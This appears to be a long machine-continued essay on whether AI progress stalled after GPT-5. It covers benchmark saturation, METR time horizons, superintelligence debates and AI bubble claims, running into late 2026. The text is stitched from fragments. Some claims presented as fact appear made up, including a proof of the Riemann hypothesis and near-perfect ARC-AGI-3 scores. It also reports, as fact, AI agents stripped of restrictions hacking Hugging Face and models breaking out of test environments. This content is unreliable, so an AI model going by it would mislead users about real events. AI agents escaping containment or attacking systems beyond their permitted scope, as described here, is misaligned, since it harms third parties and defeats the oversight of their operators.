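### What people compared GPT-5 with

In late August, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* in Obsolete, answering the articles that claimed progress had stalled. He mainly objected that the comparison was uneven, because reviewers judged GPT-5 against competitors' models from the previous few months but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology.

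OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. ChatGPT introduced most people to language models in late 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, which Lovely says was nearly a year behind what OpenAI could already do. GPT-4 followed within four months, so users saw several years of research arrive almost at once. After that, competitors began releasing models about as fast as they could train them, and the backlog of unreleased research disappeared. OpenAI had also shown o3 in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5. Lovely thinks OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5, and that it would have deserved the name more than the model that received it.

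GPT-5 looks very different from the original GPT-4, which could take in at most 33,000 tokens at a time, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5. Processing a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. By then, at least 136 newer models had also overtaken GPT-4.

This explains the disappointment well, and it leaves little reason to infer that progress had slowed from the fact that people were less surprised. The reviewers weren't foolish, though, because someone choosing which chatbot to pay for in August 2025 had no reason to care about a model from March 2023, and OpenAI had invited high expectations by saving the number 5 for this release. Lovely puts much of the blame on Altman, and concedes that GPT-5 may have been a slowdown relative to the "ludicrous pace" people had become used to.

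### Saturation

Lovely asked Wilkins which benchmarks he had in mind. Wilkins said that comparisons across several years were difficult because many old tests had fallen out of use, and he gave two examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | A few points more |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU, which left 14 points before a perfect score. No later model could have matched that gain, however capable it was. This is called saturation, when scores are so high that a test can no longer show improvement.

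On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained fewer percentage points over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, but it cut the error rate by a larger factor. GPT-3 got every problem wrong, GPT-4 got 33% wrong and GPT-5 got 6.6% wrong, so the error rate fell by a factor of three and then by a factor of five. On MMLU, GPT-5's advance was much smaller even as a proportion of errors, since GPT-4 cut the error rate fourfold, to 14%, and GPT-5 took only a few points off that.

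Lovely preferred tests that left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, and results vary with the tools and instructions a tester gives the model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o had scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version.

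Scores on New Scientist's examples had no room left to rise, but Lovely's choice of tests has the opposite bias, because scores on those tests started near the bottom. Researchers tend to build a benchmark out of problems that current models fail, so scores nearly always climb steeply in its first few years.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that calling a model "a big leap" or "a small increment" assumes a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Nobody has such a scale for AI ability, and picking better tests would not be enough to create one. So there may be no fact about whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bigger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 until someone says what they are counting.

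### The time-horizon calculation

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise. To measure task lengths, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid such people to do a range of software and research tasks and recorded their times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then gives each task to a model six times and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model is usually several times faster than a person, but its speed doesn't affect the horizon.

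The doubling time is the number of months elapsed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth in the horizon. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 33-fold, from nine seconds to five minutes. That is 5.06 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.7 months.

| Step | Horizon | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 months |
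| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 h 17 min | 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1 h 32 min to 2 h 17 min | 1.5-fold | 3.7 | 6.5 months |

Lovely compared only the growth and read these numbers as suggesting a relative slowdown, though he noted that the second gap was five months shorter. Dividing the growth by the length of each gap removes the slowdown.

The last row uses scores that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored about one and a half times as high as its OpenAI predecessor, released less than four months earlier, which is the gain expected if scores double every six or seven months. The advance understandably felt small because GPT-5 beat the previous record, Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, by only a quarter.

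### How far to trust the horizons

The tasks behind GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, so the horizon does not cover everything a person can do in that time. METR suggests thinking of the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, since a professional who knew the project would be quicker. Among tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an 80% success rate, the horizon dropped to 25 minutes.

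According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's suite also had just 14 tasks between about one and four hours long, the range over which the best models advanced in 2025. A company that trained its model on similar problems could move the line on METR's plot a long way.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's between one hour and a little over five. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out when models are compared. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that might not cancel out and that he could not test for.

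*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) presents the most difficult finding for the calculation above. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this easier range, so most of the range was covered between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the extreme case where progress through the range counts for nothing, GPT-4's advance on GPT-3 shrinks to 3.7 doublings in 34 months and GPT-5's advance on GPT-4 to 2.2 doublings in 29 months, which is clearly slower. Difficulty does rise slightly across the range, so the truth should lie between these figures and the original calculation. On this evidence, a mild slowdown between 2023 and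 2025 is possible, but a stall is not, because GPT-5 also did much better than GPT-4 on tasks well beyond 30 minutes.

### Slower than some people had forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring much faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that such progress might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was shorter than that by a factor of 3.5.

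He concluded that AI had advanced somewhat faster than its historical rate, without very large jumps. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He added that o3 might have caused a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the old average. He agreed with the columnists that pre-training was giving weaker returns than before.

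Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but he cut his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Commenters under tdo's post reached similar conclusions about the "AI 2027" scenario. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, about ten points above GPT-5's score.

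GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest forecasts. A columnist who wrote that progress was slower than the most excited people had predicted would have been right, and Greenblatt would have agreed. Several columnists wrote instead that progress had stalled, which would have been true only if the doubling time had been well above the historical 210 days.

### The sceptics' best evidence

Hardly any of the columnists made much of a randomised trial that would have supported their case better than the GPT-5 launch did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which METR published in July 2025, tested whether AI helps experienced programmers. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When AI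 was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

The sample of sixteen developers was small, and AI was least likely to help people like them, who knew their projects far better than any model could. The tools were also older than GPT-5, so the trial cannot show whether GPT-5 was an advance. It does show that a model can do well on programming tests and still fail to save an expert time. It also suggests that impressions of usefulness are unreliable, since the developers were wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. This should lower confidence equally in columnists who found GPT-5 useless and those who found it a revelation.

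METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a larger follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR suspected that the true benefit was larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which it would have helped most. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025 and doesn't support a claim about AI in general.

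Other studies had similar findings. Obsolete mentions one in which AI-written code passed its automated tests but still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's tasks, which is the half most like real work.

The sceptics' other good argument came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. GPT-5 scored about 10% and Grok 4 about 16%. Defenders of the models replied that the test's designers had chosen puzzles that AI would fail, so a low score soon after its release meant little. That is partly fair, but a system with anything like general intelligence should not need time to get used to a puzzle. The low scores were good evidence that AI was still far from human ability in one respect. However, earlier language models without a reasoning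 mode had scored close to zero, so the test was poor evidence that AI had stopped approaching human ability.

### What models could do by late 2026

METR's measure also began to saturate. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was labelling any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

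METR replaced the suite in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew more than 17-fold in the 13 months after GPT-5, doubling about every three months. METR had to estimate most of the human times in the new suite, so the working-week figure is rough. But even if it is too long by a factor of 2.3, the horizon doubled about every 4.4 months, still faster than between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Greenblatt had expected a doubling about every 170 days, and at that rate the horizon would not have reached a working week until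 the summer of 2027.

Other tests rose just as steeply:

- **FrontierMath Tier 4**, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Latent Space gives GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 as 97.6%, on the revised version.
- **ARC-AGI-3**, the successor to the puzzles that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%.
- **The Remote Labor Index**, made up of real freelance projects for which clients had paid. It counts how often a model's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system managed 2.5% in October 2025, according to Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index*. As late as April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) could say that AI still failed at over 95% of such projects. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing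 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

AI also began to solve open problems, where saturation and leaked answers are not a concern. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946, and in November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

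Together they refute the claim that benchmark progress was flattening, and they leave no grounds for treating GPT-5's failure to surprise as a sign that later models would not surprise either. Marcus and Newport could reasonably say that post-training works best in mathematics and programming because answers there are easiest to check. The Remote Labor Index is harder for them to explain this way, since its freelance projects are varied and a person has to judge the results.

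### What the 2026 results leave open

Progress is slower and much harder to measure on work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

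Sceptics can find more precise material in the AI companies' internal records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents performed for its own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used this material and similar data from Google to estimate horizons on real work at 80% reliability. His estimates were around 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he found that the gap was widening.

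Naam's comparison has weak points, some of which he discusses. The METR-style figures are extrapolations from a different index, and some of the tasks that employees hand to an agent may be impossible. But his central observation seems broadly right to me, whatever the exact multiple: OpenAI's agents in late 2026 performed on the company's own work much as GPT-5 did on METR's tidy tasks in August 2025, with about even odds of success on tasks of a couple of hours and good odds only on those under half an hour. That is a long lag behind the benchmarks, but also a large improvement on what GPT-5 could have done with the same untidy work.

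Evidence on cost per gain is mixed. A given level of ability became far cheaper to use, as falling token prices from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already shown. But the next level may still be expensive to produce. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their agents. Progress per month has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that makes better AI.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also measures progress per month rather than per dollar, so Marcus's point about Grok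 4 could still hold for the industry as a whole.

The gap between activity and results is clearest in programming, where AI is strongest. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the gap is probably delay, since a product takes longer to finish than a piece of code. Some may last, because writing code faster does little to help people decide what is worth building or persuade others to use it.

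## The claim that superintelligence was a distraction

Some writers reasoned that if GPT-5 was only a modest advance, people should stop talking about superintelligence and use the AI they had. On 19 August 2025 *The New York Times* ran *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, a guest essay by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu (2025). Marcus's essay followed two weeks later, under a headline that called imminent superintelligence a fever dream. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that superintelligence would never happen, which none of the three writers claimed.

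The headlines ran together four propositions:

1. Superintelligence is impossible.
2. LLMs will not reach it, however large they grow.
3. It will not come soon.
4. It should not guide policy or investment now.

If superintelligence is impossible, the other propositions more or less follow. Otherwise they are fairly independent. Some other method might succeed where LLMs fail, perhaps quickly. Superintelligence being far off is a reason to ignore it today only if preparing for it takes little time. And someone could expect it soon but still want governments to concentrate on other things, for instance because they think even a brilliant model would take decades to change hospitals and factories.

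### Schmidt and Xu on using existing tools

Schmidt and Xu mainly argued that superintelligence should not guide investment. They wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and crowding out useful work with existing models. They listed data centres that could cost more than $100 billion each, signing bonuses above $100 million that Meta was offering some researchers, and xAI's reported spending of $1 billion a month.

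They also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, in which more than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. This is decent evidence that LLMs alone won't reach superintelligence, but weaker evidence about how soon superintelligence could arrive, since a researcher could give that answer and still expect a newer method to succeed within ten years.

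Schmidt and Xu preferred the approach in China, where companies were putting AI into the WeChat app, hospitals, cars and home appliances, and farmers competed to improve AI tools for the harvest. *The Wall Street Journal* drew the same contrast that autumn in "China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter", which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted on his technology blog. Schmidt and Xu credited these everyday uses with making Chinese people more optimistic about AI. They described grandparents and small children enjoying the exhibits at an AI conference, but families who go to an AI conference probably liked AI already.

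The choice between chasing AGI and using today's tools is also less stark than the columnists suggested, because the companies chasing AGI built most of those tools. But their worry has some basis, since the two aims compete for chips. Josh You estimated that one giant training run would have occupied half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

The political scientist Henry Farrell saw the essay as a significant reversal. He had argued in January 2025 that Schmidt helped shape a "New Washington Consensus", which rested partly on the assumption that AGI was "right around the corner". Lichtenberg reported that Farrell now thought the consensus's assumptions were "visibly crumbling away", though Farrell admitted that he was relying on informal conversations.

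Schmidt's emphasis changed a lot during 2025, but "about-face" is too strong. In March he had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. According to Fortune (2025), they warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, and they proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. So Schmidt already opposed an all-out race before the August essay. That essay contrasts Silicon Valley's "doomsday warnings" with Chinese companies finding uses for AI, which is odd from someone who had just written a paper on superintelligence with Hendrycks. By December he was again calling the stakes of AGI immense.

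The advice to keep superintelligence out of policy was also older than GPT-5. Matt O'Shaughnessy argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2023) that AI's risks and the remedies for them were often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". GPT-4 was then six months old, and few people were writing about a stall in AI progress. His argument did not depend on a stall, so a more impressive GPT-5 would not have refuted it.

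### Wallace-Wells and "normal technology"

Wallace-Wells sent out his newsletter the day after Schmidt and Xu's essay. He opened with Katja Grace's 2023 survey of researchers' extinction estimates, then remarked that two years later "the vibes are pretty different". His examples were mostly of how prominent people talked:

- Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, preferred economic growth to AGI as a measure of progress. His message, in Wallace-Wells's paraphrase, was to wake him when world growth hit 10 percent.
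- The economist Tyler Cowen had begun to stress the "human bottleneck" that slows the use of AI.
- Altman told CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term".
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted imminent superintelligence in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", was running a $1.5 billion AI hedge fund.

The tone had changed, but hardly any of this makes superintelligence less likely. Cowen's bottleneck limits how fast people put AI to use, however capable it is. Altman still expected AI to improve continuously. Aschenbrenner started an AI hedge fund, which made 47 percent in the first half of 2025, but someone who believed superintelligence was close would have a strong reason to do that. Wallace-Wells also had no survey newer than Grace's, so he was comparing researchers' estimates from 2023 with the tone of executives and commentators in 2025.

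He thought the text of the moment was Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", whose thesis he called "an emergent conventional wisdom". The two computer scientists meant the phrase as a description of present AI, a forecast and a recommendation. Their forecast distinguishes between new methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until owners rearranged them around it. They recommend treating AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argued that staying in control would require neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

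The comparison with electricity supports the claim that adoption will be slow, but not the separate claim that humans will stay in control, because electricity never had to follow instructions. Hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but that is little evidence about whether a laboratory can control a very capable model on its own computers next year.

Wallace-Wells noticed a different ambiguity. "Normal" can mean that AI is not superhuman and has not escaped human control, or that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world and now seem ordinary. He gave many reasons to expect upheaval even from AI that was normal in both senses. By some surveys, more than half of Americans had used AI tools, a level the internet reached only after the dot-com crash. Self-driving cars were spreading through American cities after disappointing their promoters for years,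 so an early letdown did not show how a technology would turn out.

His conclusion was much more cautious than his headline, "We're already living in the post-A.I. future". He wrote that the past year should perhaps reassure people that they were not about to "sleepwalk into an encounter with Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, but he doubted it should make anyone confident about what was coming next. On the four propositions, he leaned towards "not soon" and committed to little else.

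Dave Karpf made a blunter version of the argument in his newsletter, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*. He objected to judging AI by what the next model might do, and he expected people to start judging it by what it already did. He drew a curve shooting upwards, then zoomed out to show it levelling off into an S. The drawing contains no measurements, and nobody can tell from the steep part of a real curve how far away the bend is. Karpf also called the S a "diffusion-of-innovation story", but such curves show how many people have adopted a product, whereas the forecasts he was mocking concerned how capable the product would become. He was more convincing when he insisted that critics were only holding AI companies to their own promises.

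### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

In the autumn of 2025 Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of the new book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport replied a couple of weeks later in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a post on his own site. He complained that Yudkowsky had explained why superintelligent machines would kill everyone, but not how anybody would build one. He compared this to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first explaining why he expects cloned dinosaurs.

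In Newport's account, Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had for years asked what would happen *if* a rogue AI existed, reasoning that even a very unlikely disaster deserves attention when it is bad enough. After ChatGPT appeared, they began to ask what would happen *when* one existed. To explain how this would come about, they usually argued that a slightly superhuman AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Newport dismissed this argument as "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand", pointing out that the best coding models of the time struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstration programs.

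Newport was right to ask for a mechanism. His historical argument is weaker, because it explains why people might believe something without showing that they are mistaken. He was also vague about his own position. In the comments, a safety researcher who shared his doubts about LLMs asked whether he thought superintelligence was impossible, was possible but almost certainly more than 20 years away, or might arrive within 20 years. The researcher put the odds of the last at about even, and thought anything from 20% to 80% was reasonable. He wrote that people plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure, so superintelligence was worth discussing even on a sceptic's timeline.

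He also rewrote the dinosaur story so that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Optimists said it would take five years, while sceptics called that crazy hype and said fifteen. In that situation, it would be sensible to discuss fences. This seriously weakens Newport's analogy, which is funny only because nobody is making that kind of effort to clone one.

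The researcher argued that superintelligence is possible because the human brain does things far beyond any LLM by physical means that engineers might one day copy and speed up. Another commenter replied that something can be physically possible and still stay out of reach for a very long time, as mind-reading has. He added that experts have a poor record of guessing dates, citing self-driving cars and fusion power. Both points are good, and they are compatible because the brain is strong evidence that superintelligence is possible but poor evidence about when it might arrive.

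### What "imminent" meant in Marcus's essay

Marcus is the hardest of these writers to place, because he expects AGI to arrive eventually. The words "fever dream" and "imminent" appear only in the headline of his *Times* essay, and newspaper editors usually write the headlines. The essay also circulated under the milder title "How to Rethink A.I." In the text, he mentions superintelligence once, as something believers in scaling hoped for. His only forecast about timing is that the chances of AGI arriving by 2027 "now seem remote".

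Elsewhere he was more forthcoming:

| Where | What Marcus expected |
|---|---|
| A published conversation with the software engineer Grady Booch | AGI "quite possibly before the end of this century" |
| His newsletter, June 2024 | No AGI by 2029 |
| A podcast interview | No AGI by 2027, or perhaps even 2050, but AGI by 2100 |
| Newport's *New Yorker* column, August 2025 | AGI perhaps as early as the 2030s, by methods other than LLMs |

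Marcus gave the first of these answers to Booch, who was more pessimistic, and repeated the 2029 prediction in an exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The host of the podcast, Keen On America, summarised Marcus's view. The answers are compatible if the 2030s are the earliest plausible date and 2100 is close to a safe bet, but that leaves a range of about seventy years.

Marcus's *Times* headline and his remark to Newport can both be right only if "imminent" means quite soon. The essay appeared a little over four years before the 2030s, so if superintelligence would soon follow AGI, "imminent" can mean no more than about four years away. It could mean longer if superintelligence would take much longer than AGI, but Marcus didn't say so. Few readers told that a fever dream was breaking would have guessed that he thought human-level AI possible in the next decade.

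They could not have learned it from the essay, which doesn't say when AGI will become likely. The closest it comes to a date for AGI is his prediction that neurosymbolic AI might eclipse pure scaling by the end of the decade. Readers of *The New Yorker* had seen the 2030s date three weeks earlier.

In the terms of a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had stated his concern about rapid technical progress without matching progress on aligning AI with human values. His *Times* essay left out that concern and did not mention loss of control. He called there for laws against misinformation, deepfakes, cybercrime and other present harms. He argued that governments should stop planning around the industry's forecasts, not that they should leave AI alone.

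| Writer, 2025 | Impossible? | Out of reach for LLMs? | Not soon? | No guide to policy or investment now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Xu | No | Probably | Uncertain | Yes, chiefly for investment |
| Wallace-Wells | No | No firm view | Leans towards yes | No firm view |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not their argument | Not their argument | Yes, as far as effects on society go | Yes |
| Karpf | Doesn't say | Doubts that scale is enough | Yes | Yes, judge what exists |
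| Newport | Doesn't say | Yes | Yes, without a date | Yes |
| Marcus | No | Yes | Yes, for a few years | Yes, but regulate present harms |

### The same writers in 2026

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport responded the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He still held that LLMs would not be nearly enough, and that superintelligence was "many, many key technical innovations away", if it was possible at all.

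But Newport now wanted somebody to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, OpenAI had run experiments that led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Newport, the company had stripped restrictions from a swarm of AI agents because it badly wanted a high score on a hacking test. He likened this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He argued that people who think they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever care less about the damage they do along the way.

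Newport had gone from calling superintelligence a distraction to treating belief in it as a public danger, though he found superintelligence itself no more plausible than before. This position is coherent, because a government can restrain people who act recklessly on a belief whether or not the belief is true. But Newport attributes the recklessness to the odd convictions of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one commenter noted that models from Meta and from the Chinese Kimi series had also broken out of their test environments. If competition alone produces such behaviour, it would continue even if the two companies gave up their beliefs.

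Newport also dismissed self-improving AI again, as a trope that futurists had peddled since the 1960s. In 2025 he could point to the weakness of coding models. But by late 2026 METR was estimating that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, so that argument was no longer enough to dismiss the idea. He could fairly answer that AI which speeds up human researchers is still well short of AI that designs its own successor. His reminder that AI is not the same as LLMs also weakens his case, because if other kinds of AI are advancing, the limits of LLMs don't settle whether superintelligence is coming.

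One of his readers did argue that superintelligence is impossible. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. People can sometimes see that such a statement is true, the reader reasoned, so a machine following fixed rules will always need human help somewhere. But the reader defined superintelligence as a machine that never errs and beats people at every kind of problem. He accepted that a machine that only made fewer mistakes than people could outperform them at most economically valuable work. People make mistakes too, and a machine would not have to settle every question in logic to be far better than they are at science or strategy.

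In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) still doubted short timelines. Musk had just forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus recalled that in April 2024 Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. He said he had offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and had received no reply. He maintained that machines still struggled with "a zillion things" that smart people could usually do, such as not making things up.

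A week later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the scenario described by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus blamed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" for making matters worse. But Marcus, whose view had changed less than Newport's, also defended Coxon against smears, said some of his claims were true, and agreed that AI posed many real risks.

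Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position more. In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which sets out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, though they did not assume this would end in superintelligence. They still thought people and organisations would set the pace of AI's effects. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy, but now they urged institutional reform and called society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

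The same month, the AI Futures Project, which had published "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, which is narrow evidence for so large a change. The group's forecasters all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Marcus had called that deadline remote, if his "by 2027" includes the year itself. If no such system exists by the end of 2027, he will have been right about the date, though that would not refute a forecast of roughly even odds.

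## The claim that AI investment was a bubble

On 20 August 2025, Michael Hiltzik, the business columnist of the *Los Angeles Times*, told readers to say farewell to the AI bubble and get ready for a crash. He wrote that the mood had changed on the day GPT-5 came out. Anyone who took this as advice to sell AI shares would have been worse off by December 2026 than if they had held them. It is harder to say whether Hiltzik was wrong about the bubble, partly because writers used the word to mean several different things.

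### Overpriced shares, surplus data centres and worthless software

*Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025) describes a bubble as a period when prices rise much faster than the value of what people are buying. Buyers pay because they expect to sell for more later, so prices hold only while enough people share that expectation. An AI bubble would mean that shares in companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cost more than the companies' future profits can justify.

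Other writers used "bubble" to mean that technology companies were building more data centres than customers would ever pay for. A few meant that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was worth so little that nearly all the money spent on it was wasted.

AI could change the world even if it is overpriced and overbuilt. Authers (2025), in *Assume AI Bubble. What Difference Would It Make?*, wrote in Bloomberg that canals, railways, cars and the internet all began with bubbles that burst. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, wrote that enthusiasts can be right about a technology while the businesses at its cutting edge fail to profit from it. Thornhill's forecast of a crash and then a golden age was based on the work of Carlota Perez. According to Lichtenberg's summary, Perez found the same sequence in technological revolutions since the late 18th century.

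Hardly anyone argued that AI was completely worthless. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, an interviewer asked the technology writer Ed Zitron whether believing in the bubble required thinking the technology was bad. Zitron answered that LLMs were "not a bad idea" on their face and did somewhat interesting things, but objected that they cost five to ten times what they earned. He has been much ruder elsewhere, but his case is mostly about costs and revenue.

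### $560 billion against $35 billion

In the *New Yorker*, Newport repeated Zitron's most famous comparison, that the biggest technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI-related capital goods "in the past eighteen months" against AI revenues of about $35 billion. The period is wrong. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, published in July 2025, added up spending for the calendar years 2024 and 2025, including money that the companies had only promised to spend by December.

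His figures for 2025 were as follows.

| Company | Capital spending | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn | $13bn |
| Amazon | $105bn | $5bn |
| Google | $75bn | $7.7bn at most |
| Meta | $72bn | $2bn to $3bn |
| Tesla | $11bn | None |

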